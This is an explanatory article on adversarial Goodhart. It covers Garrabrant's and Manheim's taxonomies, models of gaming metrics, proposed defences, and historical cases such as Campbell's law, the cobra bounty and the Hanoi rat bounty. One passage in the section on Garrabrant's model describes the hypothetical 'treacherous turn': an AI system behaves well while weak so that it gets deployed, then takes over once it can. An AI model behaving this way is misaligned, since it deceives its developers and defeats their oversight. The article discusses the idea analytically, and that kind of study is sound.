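# Adversarial Goodhart: when other agents game a proxy that became a target

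## What adversarial Goodhart means

Adversarial Goodhart is one way a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone uses it to make decisions. Other people or machines learn what the measure is and arrange to score well on it for their own purposes. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the category in a December 2017 post, as the last of four mechanisms that he thought people were lumping together as Goodhart's law.

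The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to hold down inflation by setting targets for a monetary aggregate, a total such as cash plus bank deposits, which they hoped would be easier to control. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after the oil shock, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in whichever aggregate a country had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any pattern found in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

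Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Her example was that the more everyone expects an upper second in exams, the less anyone can learn from that grade about the student who has it. Goodhart's sentence concerns a relationship between two quantities. Strathern's leaves out the second, which makes it easier to remember and harder to test.

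*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes a goal, G, from a metric, or proxy, M. Both are functions that give every possible state of the system a number. The goal is what the regulator, the person or body in charge, really wants. Regulators know too little to act on G itself, so they act on M, and in the simplest case they accept only the states where M reaches some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse. An agent is another party with a goal of its own who can act on the same system. In an example from the EA Forum's entry on the law, a university (the regulator) wants good research (the goal) and promotes people by the number of papers they publish (the metric), so a researcher (the agent) splits one planned paper into three incomplete ones.

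Garrabrant illustrated his four mechanisms with basketball, and MIRI's *New paper*, a blog announcement of the 2018 work, repeats the examples. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Selecting for height also selects for whatever separates height from ability, so the best player is only 6 ft 3 in, and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the metric takes values far outside the range where the correlation was observed, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in, who needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart comes from acting on a correlate that does not produce the goal, as when someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. The example of adversarial Goodhart is an aspiring professional who lies about his height.

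Real players do this. In June 2003 the *New York Times* quoted a Stanford graduate named Collins, who had told the college's sports information officer in his junior year that he wanted to be seven feet tall and had been listed at that height ever since. A chiropractor in the same article thought a player might gain an extra inch and a half by hanging upside down and being measured first thing in the morning.

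### Garrabrant's model

Garrabrant calls the goal V and the proxy U, and adds an agent, A, with a different goal, W. The regulator optimises U because U and V have been correlated in the past. V and W depend on the same resources, so more of one tends to mean less of the other. A knows that the regulator will pick whatever scores high on U, so A only has to make sure that the states with high U also have high W. The regulator then picks one of those states and brings about W. In the basketball example, V is a team that plays well, U is listed height, W is a contract for this particular player, and the shared resource is a place on the team.

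The weakest step is the assumption that V and W are opposed. Scarcity puts them in partial conflict at most. A player who adds two inches to his listed height may also be the best on the court, in which case the team has lost nothing. The model needs only the weaker assumption that the easiest way for A to raise U does little or nothing for V.

A doesn't need control over everything, either. Garrabrant points out that an adversary can more easily tamper with the few states where the proxy is extreme than with all of them. The harder a regulator optimises, the fewer states it chooses from, and the fewer A has to corrupt. Adversarial failure can therefore occur through extremal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant add that an agent can also work by increasing noise or changing causal relationships.

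Adversarial Goodhart differs from the other categories in that the correlation breaks because someone gains by breaking it. Collins added his inches because scouts would read the result, whereas a tape measure's error is the same whether or not they read it. For anyone choosing a metric, data from before it had consequences can give a fair idea of its noise, but very little idea of how reliable it will be once people know what it is for.

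Two of Garrabrant's further examples come from AI theory, and in both the agent is a candidate for selection, as the basketball player is. One is the treacherous turn. Suppose developers train an AI system and keep it if it behaves well. V is the system doing what people want forever. U is the system doing what people want in the training cases, where it lacks the power to take over. W is whatever the system would do with the universe if nobody could stop it. A system that aims at W and understands its own position has reason to behave well while it is weak, because developers deploy systems that behave well. Once it is strong enough to take over, it no longer has that reason and stops behaving well.

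The other example involves the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that is too demanding for any real computer to run exactly. It considers every program that could have produced the data seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions of what comes next. Programs that predict wrongly are dropped. Some of the remaining programs might contain agents, such as the inhabitants of a simulated world who have worked out that somebody outside is acting on these predictions. They could predict correctly for a long time to keep their weight, then predict falsely when doing so would move the outside world in a direction they like. Here V is predicting well forever, U is predicting well for a while, and W is influence over the world through later predictions.

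In both cases the gap between U and V lies in the future. A longer spotless record does not help much, because a patient agent would produce the same record. Both stories describe the form such a failure would take, and Garrabrant does not say how likely either one is.

### Was this Goodhart's own law?

Garrabrant calls adversarial Goodhart the primary mechanism behind the original law. David Manheim, who later wrote the 2018 paper with him, commented under the post that it was the only one of the four that Goodhart might have intended. Goodhart's own account partly supports them. He writes that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a relationship that held under one policy may not hold under another. When the controls change, so does the behaviour of those subject to them, who now usually have an incentive to adjust to meet the target.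 Radix UK's *Big data*, by a writer who had interviewed Goodhart, gives the same explanation, saying that once a figure became a target, bankers put in extra effort or interpreted their work slightly differently to please their superiors.

But that is hindsight, because in 1975 Goodhart had a pattern and no mechanism for it. His account also gives the regulator a role that Garrabrant's model leaves out. Authorities who have announced a target like to show that they hit it, and *Goodhart’s law* describes them changing their own behaviour, or holding back when they notice manipulation, so that they can claim success. The regulator in the U, V, W model is honest and gets deceived. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others first discussed, since nobody had laid the terms out formally. Ordinary usage has meanwhile moved towards the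 adversarial reading. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, define the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, which would exclude regressional Goodhart.

### Objections to the category

In 2019 Grue_Slinky, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, listed some dissatisfactions with the taxonomy and then expanded them into a commentary. To Grue_Slinky, the adversarial category seemed too broad to be of much use. Grue_Slinky also objected that it is defined in terms of agents, while regressional, extremal and perhaps causal Goodhart are defined statistically. This difference makes it hard to show that the categories do not overlap, or that together they cover everything.

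Two examples illustrate the complaint about breadth. Suppose a tax takes 15% of income from anyone who earns above some line and 10% from everyone else. People just above the line would be better off earning a little less, and some will openly do so. Executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, had bonuses that depended on reported earnings, and they inflated the reports. Both groups respond to a rule in their own interest, but only the executives corrupt the information the rule relies on. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a case that is harder to classify. As a person gains power, others give way to them more often in arguments, so agreement becomes weaker evidence that the person is right. Some of those who agree may be deceiving the powerful person on purpose. Others simply submit, without hostility, and the author could not tell which type of Goodhart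 that is.

Grue_Slinky came to accept the mixed vocabulary because no single formalism seems to fit the phenomenon, but still thought the category, though worth having, was too broad and needed dividing. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* instead tries to sort the causes of Goodhart problems under the three headings in its title.

Manheim replied to the commentary that he and Garrabrant had always regarded the adversarial case as less clear than the rest. His main point was that every multi-agent failure is really a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This resolves the problem of mixed vocabulary fairly well. "Regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how a correlation breaks down, while "adversarial" describes who caused the breakdown and why, so one event can be both extremal and adversarial. The drawback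 is that adversarial Goodhart is no longer a fourth item on the same list. The reply also doesn't address the problem of breadth, for which Manheim had a separate remedy.

### Five ways for several agents to fail

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as a case where an agent that can do well in some circumstances acts in a way that harms its own results because of what other agents do. The definition covers cases with and without malice. The paper then divides these failures into five modes.

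Accidental steering occurs when several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not foresee. In Manheim's simplest model, each agent *i* can push a metric up by αᵢ, and raising it past a threshold *a* works against the goal. Every αᵢ is smaller than *a*, so no agent could do the damage alone, but their sum is larger. Similarly, fishing fleets in separate regions that each see only their local catch can together deplete a whole fish population. Manheim also cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

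Coordination failure is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible. Scientists may all benefit from one another's research but still compete for a fixed pool of money, and the effort they put into winning grants does not go into their research. Manheim writes that the loss is sometimes big enough to leave everyone worse off.

Accidental steering and coordination failure don't need a hostile party, but adversarial misalignment involves an opponent who has a model of the victim and looks for cases where the victim's own model does badly. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, a draft of the list that Manheim posted for comment, gives the example of a chess engine that chooses the openings in which its opponent is weakest. The 2019 paper gives a costlier example from electricity markets, some of which set prices with an optimisation program whose criteria are public. A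 power plant owner who knows the criteria can schedule maintenance to move the price, as Enron legally did.

In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent manipulates the evidence. A seller can post false reviews, or discourage reviews from the customers most likely to be dissatisfied, which makes the average wrong even though every review on the page is genuine. In goal co-option, the opponent gains control of a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and changes the victim's reward function, outputs or training data. In a label-flipping attack, for example, changing a limited number of the labels a classifier learns from can badly damage its performance.

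Goal co-option is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the claim that every multi-agent failure is ultimately a single-agent failure. In one of Manheim's variants, the opponent intercepts and modifies the victim's output. The victim's metric and model of the world may both be perfectly good. This looks more like tampering than a proxy failing under optimization pressure, and it is hard to say which single-agent mechanism it would be an instance of.

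Garrabrant's category covers the modes that involve an opponent, and adversarial misalignment is the closest match to his model. An opponent need not be hostile. The player who adds two inches has nothing against the scouts, but his goal differs from theirs and he knows what they measure. The U, V, W argument requires only those two conditions.

It is unclear how firm the boundaries between the modes are. In the draft, Manheim intended the list to be exhaustive and free of overlaps but was not sure that it was either. The published version calls it conceptually complete, while allowing that three or more parties might fail in ways that two cannot. The draftّs category of goal co-option included attackers who find a quirk in the victim's goal function and use it to make the victim pursue something else, but the paper moves this case to adversarial misalignment. Market manipulation also straddles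 a boundary. A trader who buys to start a price movement, and then profits from those who follow, is exploiting the victim's model if the trades are real. If the trader places orders only to cancel them a moment later, Manheim classifies the same scheme as spoofing.

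## Models of the subtypes, and the defences they suggest

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into two subtypes, according to whether the regulator has offered the agent an incentive. In adversarial misalignment, the regulator has offered none, but the agent has a goal that the regulator doesn't know about or isn't wary enough of, and acts on the system knowing which metric the regulator will later use for selection. In a cobra effect, the regulator rewards the agent for raising the metric, hoping this will serve the regulator's goal, but the agent raises it in a way that doesn't. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

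The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. No one pays a basketball player directly for his height, but a contract may depend on his listed height, and he might well call that an incentive. The distinction matters most in choosing a defence. A regulator can change or withdraw a reward it has offered, but that doesn't work against an agent who wants something the regulator never offered.

### Misalignment: the agent selects first

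The 2018 paper models adversarial misalignment with two metrics:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

G_R and M_R are the regulator's goal and metric, and G_A and M_A are the agent's. X is everything besides the goal that affects the regulator's metric. The agent picks M_A after seeing M_R.

Suppose a buyer (the regulator) wants a flat that is good to live in (G_R), but judges flats by a short viewing (M_R), in which fresh decoration (X) also counts. The estate agent chooses which flats to show her and wants a high commission (G_A), which is unrelated to decoration or quality. Let X be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and let G_R and G_A each be −1 or 1, giving 16 equally common kinds of flat. The buyer shortlists every flat with M_R of at least 2. The six kinds that pass are the four with X at 3 and the two with X at 1 that are also good to live in.

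If the estate agent goes first and shows the buyer only the flats with M_A = 3, four kinds remain: freshly decorated flats with a high commission and shabby flats with a low one, each either good or bad to live in. She rejects the shabby flats, even the good ones, and shortlists the others.

| | Average G_R | Average G_A |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer selects from all 16 kinds | 1/3 | 0 |
| Estate agent filters, before the buyer selects | 0 | 0 |
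| Estate agent filters, then the buyer selects | 0 | 1 |

The filter earns the estate agent nothing until the buyer selects from the list. Manheim, who reused the model in his 2019 paper, calls the agent's choice of metric "purely parasitic" for this reason. The filter is also hard to spot, because anyone who checked the list for a bias towards high commissions would find none.

The model doesn't explain why the estate agent would use such a roundabout filter. If he simply hid every low-commission flat, his average would also be 1, and the buyer would keep her 1/3. The filter makes sense only if he can't select for commission openly, or wants his list to pass an inspection.

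The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Suppose X, G_R and G_A are independent standard normal variables (bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the regulator keeps the top 10% of states by M_R. The correlation between G_A and M_A is 0 over all states, but about 0.85 among the states the regulator keeps. Selecting for a high M_R also selects for a high X, so X is nearly always positive in the kept states, and G_A · X rises and falls with G_A.

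Manheim and Garrabrant claim that the correlation over all states is zero when X is normal with any mean μ, but this is true only if μ is 0. The covariance of G_A and M_A is μ times the variance of G_A. If most flats on the market were freshly decorated, filtering on M_A would favour high commissions before the buyer had looked at anything, and the filter would no longer be purely parasitic.

Manheim's 2019 paper adds a model in which an opponent exploits noise. The victim wants some quantity x to be high, and the opponent wants it to be low. The victim sees only a noisy reading of x, and the opponent can tell which readings are noisiest and steer the victim towards them. If the true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, an item that reads 2 has a true value of 1 on average. If the noise has variance 9, the same reading corresponds to an average true value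 of 0.2. The victim still picks the highest readings, but they are now mostly due to noise. The opponent has deliberately worsened regressional Goodhart, which would have occurred anyway.

### Cobra effects: the agent works for the reward

For cobra effects the 2018 paper has a single formula:

G_AR = G_A0 + M_R

G_A0 is what the agent wanted before the regulator stepped in, and G_AR is what it wants afterwards. The reward adds the metric, M_R, to the agent's original goal, but doesn't add the regulator's goal. The agent therefore has reason to look for the way of raising M_R that interferes least with G_A0.

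The paper uses this formula for two kinds of cobra effect. In the normal kind, the agent changes a cause of the metric, Y, that the regulator had not observed or that had always been constant, as cobra breeding presumably was before the bounty. In the non-causal kind, the agent only selects among cases that already exist.

A contractor whose pay depends on how much pupils' test scores rise could game the measure in two ways. He could give the first test in a way that keeps scores low, which would be a normal cobra effect, or he could enrol only the pupils who did worst on it. Suppose the test has a mean of 100 and a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in scores reflects lasting differences between pupils and the rest is luck on the day. If the pupils he enrols averaged 80, they had more than their share of bad luck. On a second test they will average about 100 + 0.8 × (80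 − 100) = 84, without any teaching.

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) mentions both practices as rumours from American programmes for pupils who had fallen behind. Every score in the file is genuine, so an audit would catch the enrolment trick only if it checked who was enrolled. A regulator who knew the test's reliability could measure gains from 84, or compare the pupils with similar ones who got no extra teaching.

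Campbell's example from employment offices rests on more than rumour. When managers rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, which is known as "creaming". Rating them by the number of cases they handled led to quick, ineffective interviews. Like the contractor who picks the weakest candidates, the placement officer who picks the strongest gets credit for a result that comes partly from whom they chose. Creaming is probably more harmful, because the contractor's pupils are at least the ones the programme was for.

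### Keeping the metric secret

In all these models, the agent has to know or guess the metric, have some influence over X or another cause of the metric, and gain something from a high score. The regulator has to select or reward strongly enough to make the agent's effort worthwhile. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses defences that weaken one or another of these conditions, though each defence has drawbacks.

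Keeping a metric secret denies agents the knowledge they need to game it, just as pupils sitting an exam know the subject but not the questions. Manheim points out that people must still understand the goal, or the rewards look arbitrary and motivate nobody. Secrecy also wears off as people see who gets rewarded and infer the rule, so a secret metric is best used once and then replaced, like an exam paper. Even then, anyone who knows what sort of question usually comes up has an unfair advantage. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, make the same complaint about inequality between insiders and outsiders.

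Secrecy can also increase the regulator's errors. Suppose that applicants with a true score of 100 or more will repay a loan, and that anyone can add up to 10 points with tricks such as holding several credit cards. A bank that expects this sets its cutoff at 110. If the cutoff is public, everyone with a true score of 100 or more can reach it and get the loan, and nobody else can. If it is secret, an applicant at 102 who guesses that it is 107 will raise their score only to 107, and the bank will turn away someone who would have repaid.

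Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error the price of opacity. They prove that small mistakes in people's guesses about a rule can cause much larger errors in the decisions, because so many people move to just beside the line. In their experiments on a large set of loan requests, secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer people to learn from. The German credit score SCHUFA is secret, but a data-donation platform still collected samples from the public to reverse-engineer it.

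Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who respond to a weighted average of past rules, as applicants do when universities publish earlier cut-offs. In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or ten when γ = 0.9, where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly people forget old rules.

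Both results compare secrecy with a published rule that already accounts for gaming. A regulator without such a rule might do better by keeping its rule secret, and Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which secrecy reduced errors.

### Randomising, or choosing the metric afterwards

Randomisation works even if the regulator publishes the whole procedure, because the agent still can't predict the draw. In the example of the flats, suppose the buyer tosses a coin to decide whether decoration counts in a flat's favour (G_R + X) or against it (G_R − X). After the estate agent's filter, one side of the coin leads her to the freshly decorated flats with high commissions and the other to the shabby flats with low ones, so his expected gain is zero. If he therefore stops filtering, the buyer gets her average of 1/3 whichever way the coin falls.

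The example is easier than most real situations because it includes a second metric whose error is the exact opposite of the first's. A buyer who had both metrics could add them to cancel out X.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, give more general conditions under which randomising helps. If even the best single rule makes mistakes, and two equally good rules exist that people can't game with the same response, tossing a coin between the two works better than using either alone. They think this could happen fairly often, since two good rules may rely on different facts about a person, and faking both sets is harder. The best random mix can never do worse than the best single rule, because a regulator can put all the weight on that rule. Earlier, Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, had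 found that with a single feature and simple manipulation costs, everyone does best by showing their true features under the most efficient random rule.

Randomised rules are less fair, because two people with the same record can get different answers. Geary and Gouk concede that existing regulations may limit the use of such rules. Manheim adds that random weights match the real goal less well than chosen ones, and that uncertainty about the reward weakens the motive for honest work as well as for gaming.

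A regulator can also choose the metric after everyone has acted, which reverses the order in the misalignment model, where the agent chooses second. The regulator can then ignore or punish any gaming it finds. But it also gains a great deal of discretion, which it may use to justify a decision it had already made or may be bribed to misuse. To limit this discretion, Manheim proposes announcing a set of measures in advance and deciding afterwards only which to drop or how to weight them, preferably through an uninvolved third party. The feedback still arrives late, which makes it less useful to people trying to improve.

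### More metrics, weaker rewards

Adding metrics reduces what an agent can achieve by influencing any one of them. Campbell assumed that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, though he noted that Ridgeway, another writer on performance measures, doubted it. The benefit depends on whether the indicators share a weakness. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, the journal version of his paper, observes that testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to stop cheating on tests. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recommends combining metrics because their errors partly average out, but its analysis leaves out adversaries. Errors average out when they are independent, and an agent who can push several metrics the same way makes their errors correlated.

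More metrics also make it harder for people to see what they should be doing and for the regulator to foresee every trick. No list of metrics can be complete either. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education don't affect it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites Wang and Huang's general proof that an agent that optimises an evaluation with a finite number of dimensions must under-invest in the qualities that the evaluation omits.

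Capping the reward weakens the motive to game the proxy. A salesperson whose bonus depends on reaching a fixed number has less reason to steal colleagues' customers than one who earns more with every sale. But people may stop once they reach the target. Manheim argues that this happened with emissions limits, which gave nobody a reason to go further. A limit can also turn into a target. When regulators capped the hours flight crews could work, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible, and some may have ended up more overworked than before.

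Caps make sense against cobra effects, where agents game the proxy to get the reward, but they help much less against misalignment. If the buyer lowers her bar from 2 to 0 after the estate agent has filtered the list, the same flats pass, and he still collects a high commission on each. Manheim's 2019 paper likewise concludes that settling for a good-enough result can keep a system from over-optimising by accident but doesn't protect it from an agent trying to exploit it.

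Garrabrant proposes the opposite approach in his 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that adversaries have little or no control over which option wins. Suppose someone whose complicated goals include going to Mars searches for a plan. An adversary within the search process might propose building a superintelligence that gets them there but also kills them. If plans are judged only on speed, that one may lose to a plan for building a rocket quickly, because anything the adversary adds takes time.

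Hard selection removes an adversary's baggage only when the baggage lowers the score. If the buyer raises her bar to 4, she gets only flats that are good to live in, even after the estate agent's filter, because X can't go above 3. But the agent still gets his high commission, since commission doesn't affect a flat's score. Garrabrant stresses that hard selection is not a good plan and writes that "it is just all I have". The fastest route to Mars would probably involve acceleration that no passenger could survive, so the plan would fail through extremal Goodhart instead.

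### Metrics that make honest work pay

The defences so far treat any response to the metric as a threat. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can also respond by getting better at what the regulator cares about, and ask when a metric can lead them to do so. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator can't see the actions, only features that depend on them, such as test scores.

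Their main example is a student with a test and some homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 units to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 to the homework alone. Cheating or copying is the fastest way to raise a single mark, but matching an hour of study on both marks would take 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. A teacher who weights the two marks equally therefore makes studying the best choice. If marks rise in proportion to these units, making the test worth 80% of the grade would make cheating the better choice, because an hour of cheating would then be worth 2.4 and an hour of study only 2.

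If cheating and copying each added 5 units an hour, 48 minutes of dishonesty would match an hour of study. No grading scheme based on these two marks could then get the student to study, provided that it never penalised higher marks. The general theorem is that no such scheme works if the agent can swap the desired effort for other effort that achieves at least the same features in less time. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum is enough.

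This is a better reason to use several metrics than averaging out errors. Students do better by studying because it raises both marks, while each form of cheating raises only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a review site could rank restaurants by both ratings and visits. An owner can pay people to write reviews or to check in, but better food improves both figures.

The evaluator has to know how productive each kind of cheating is, and in practice it may not. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers, before adopting a metric, try to imagine how people would exploit it. The model also assumes that the agent wants only a high score, which amounts to dropping G_A0 from the cobra formula. It therefore doesn't cover the estate agent, who cares about the buyer's score only as a way to earn his commission.

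Later work relaxes some of the other assumptions. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions and to agents who don't fully understand the rule or how their efforts affect it. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) considers the case where gaming is easier than any form of improvement. A single decision can't induce improvement there, but a series of levels, with promotion and relegation between them, can in the long run.

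## Historical cases: Campbell's law, the cobra story and the Hanoi rat bounty

In a 1976 paper on how to tell whether government programmes work, the American social psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it monitors. Most writers now call this Campbell's law, but Campbell counted two laws in it, one that the indicator becomes less accurate and another that the thing it measures gets worse. One can happen without the other. For example, when a basketball player lies about his height, the listed heights become less accurate, but nobody plays differently.

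Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal". He began with Chicago, where officials guarded elections with elaborate precautions and the census with hardly any. But people trusted the census and were suspicious of the vote counts, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had constantly tried to corrupt them, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

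### Clearance rates and test scores

Some American police departments came under pressure from administrators and the public when their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved, was low. Campbell's account of what followed comes from Skolnick's 1966 study of policing. Suppose residents report 100 burglaries and the police solve 30. If officers never write down 40 of the unsolved complaints, the rate rises from 30% to 50% (30 out of 60). This is hard to check because nobody else records the complaints. Officers can also reach 50% by getting a burglar they have already caught to confess to 20 of the unsolved burglaries.

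The confessions came from plea bargaining, in which a prisoner agrees to plead guilty in return for a known punishment, saving the court a trial. Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by admitting to more earlier burglaries. He believed many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. Unrecorded complaints mainly distort the statistic, but the confessions also corrupt the justice system, because the men who admit to the most crimes get the lightest sentences and the police presumably stop looking for the real burglars.

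In Texarkana, private contractors used teaching machines and individual instruction to teach children who had fallen behind at school. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test, which they had done. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, they were claiming that the metric was the goal.

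Campbell reports that most people found this scandalous but were still debating a milder practice, coaching pupils on similar questions from other tests. He thought that achievement tests may well be good indicators as long as teachers aim at general competence, but that once teachers aim at the scores, the tests become less informative and the teaching gets worse. In a later study of such contracts, the Seattle teachers' union acted as watchdog, and Campbell wanted outside checks like this to be a permanent part of evaluation.

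### How Campbell's law relates to Goodhart's

Campbell probably noticed the problem before Goodhart. He presented a version of his paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart's remark in Sydney. His priority is less clear if that version lacked the sentence now known as Campbell's law, but he had already compared social indicators to votes in 1971. Manheim and Garrabrant write that his law "arguably has scholarly precedence". Manheim later wrote, citing Rodamar, that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently.

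Campbell's law is closer to adversarial Goodhart than Goodhart's own law is. Goodhart's law is about a statistical regularity that collapses when someone relies on it for control, which can happen even if nobody cheats. Campbell's law is about people who corrupt a measure because decisions depend on it, which also damages the process behind the measure. Under Campbell's law, heavier use of a measure brings more corruption, and researchers could test this by comparing the same measure in places that rely on it to different degrees.

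Manheim and Garrabrant link Campbell's law most closely to adversarial misalignment, the subtype in which the regulator has offered the agent no incentive, and use "Campbell's Law" as the heading for their model of it. This fits Chicago's elections fairly well, since the people who tampered with votes wanted power, which the city awarded by vote count. It doesn't fit Texarkana, where the contractors earned more when scores rose, so by the paper's own division theirs was a cobra effect. The police were also responding to pressure over their clearance rate. Campbell's sentence refers only to using an indicator in decisions, which includes both selecting people by it and paying them by it, so his law is better read as covering both subtypes.

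### The cobra story

The story of the Indian cobra breeders usually ends with the British cancelling the bounty and the breeders releasing their worthless snakes. The German economist Horst Siebert named the cobra effect after it in 2001. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the story back through newspapers and government files, and finds much less evidence for it than Siebert's readers might expect.

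In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province of British India, began paying two annas (threepence) for every venomous snake. People brought in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. Over the full year the province paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 it halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. In September the *Morning Advertiser* reported that the government seemed to have found killing snakes too expensive. It mentioned an allegation that some people bred cobras for the money, but added that the province had so much wild scrub that the supply of snakes to catch seemed unlimited.

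In 1877 the government of Bombay decided against raising its rewards because there could be "little doubt" that this would encourage people to breed snakes, though it cited no case of this happening. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society, whose honorary secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied that breeding was "highly improbable". As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity. He thought the rumour came from people who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. In 1891 Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the India Office, also dismissed the objection, arguing that snakes grow too slowly for breeding to pay.

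These denials did not end the rumour. Hansard (1907), the record of the British Parliament, shows that in April 1907 an MP named Rees asked the Secretary of State for India, John Morley, about the effect of rewards "in encouraging professional snake charmers to breed poisonous snakes". Rees took it for granted that rewards had this effect. Morley neither confirmed nor denied it. He answered that local governments could offer rewards if they wished, and that he saw no reason to interfere, since the total for all India was usually no more than £200 a year.

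The documents show that officials feared people would breed cobras and that this fear influenced policy in 1877, but they do not show that anyone bred them. Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The Madras government responded in 1873 by reducing the reward, whereas in the story the government suddenly cancels it. The society rescues snakes and wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", so it is not neutral, but it does quote the 1877 resolution, the document that helps its case least.

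However, its evidence against breeding is weaker than it suggests. It describes Phipson's reply as an expert investigation, but he seems to have answered from general knowledge. His letter also undermines Fayrer's argument, because a breeder would not have had to wait for snakes to grow if officials paid for newly hatched ones. A few people might have bred snakes at home without ever appearing in any file. That possibility leaves the question slightly open, but it doesn't justify continuing to tell the story as fact.

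Phipson did describe people keeping eggs until they hatched, but that would hardly count as a cobra effect. It raised the number of snakes handed in, though those snakes would have hatched in the wild anyway, and Phipson thought the government should encourage the practice. At worst the government overpaid, because many of the hatchlings would have died before they could bite anyone.

### The Hanoi rat bounty

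The evidence for the Hanoi rat bounty is much better. In 1902 the city's French rulers feared that bubonic plague would arrive from southern China, and brown rats had settled in the new sewers. Sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike, so the city offered the public a cent or so for each dead rat. The historian Michael Vann explains in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018) that officials asked people to bring only the tails because they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall.

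Vann came across the campaign in a French colonial archive file called "Destruction of Animals in the City". It held about a hundred forms listing the number of rats killed each day in two districts, from April to July 1902. He told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that the daily totals began at a few hundred and that days with 7,000 to 14,000 became common. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives 20,112 for 21 June. The totals later fell to a few thousand, then a few hundred, then a few dozen, and the last form reported none. Nothing in the file explained why, and Vann spent years piecing the story together from other archives, memoirs and medical records.

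About three months into the campaign, officials learned that rats without tails were running around just outside the city. People had been cutting off the tails and letting the rats go so that they could breed. Officials then found rat farms in the suburban villages and a black market in rats from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

In the model of a cobra effect, the regulator's goal was fewer rats in Hanoi, and its metric was the number of tails. Cutting off a tail and releasing the rat raises the metric without reducing the number of rats, which grows once the rat breeds. Farming rats, as the cobra breeders supposedly did with snakes, also raises the metric through a cause the regulator had not considered. Both are normal cobra effects. The black market is closer to the non-causal kind, because the dealers created no new rats and only took advantage of a count that ignored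 where a tail came from. How harmful this was depends on what they transported. In Gilbert's interview, dealers brought tails to Hanoi, which would waste money but do little else. In Franceschini's, they brought rats and other rodents, and if any were alive, the bounty was adding to the risk of plague.

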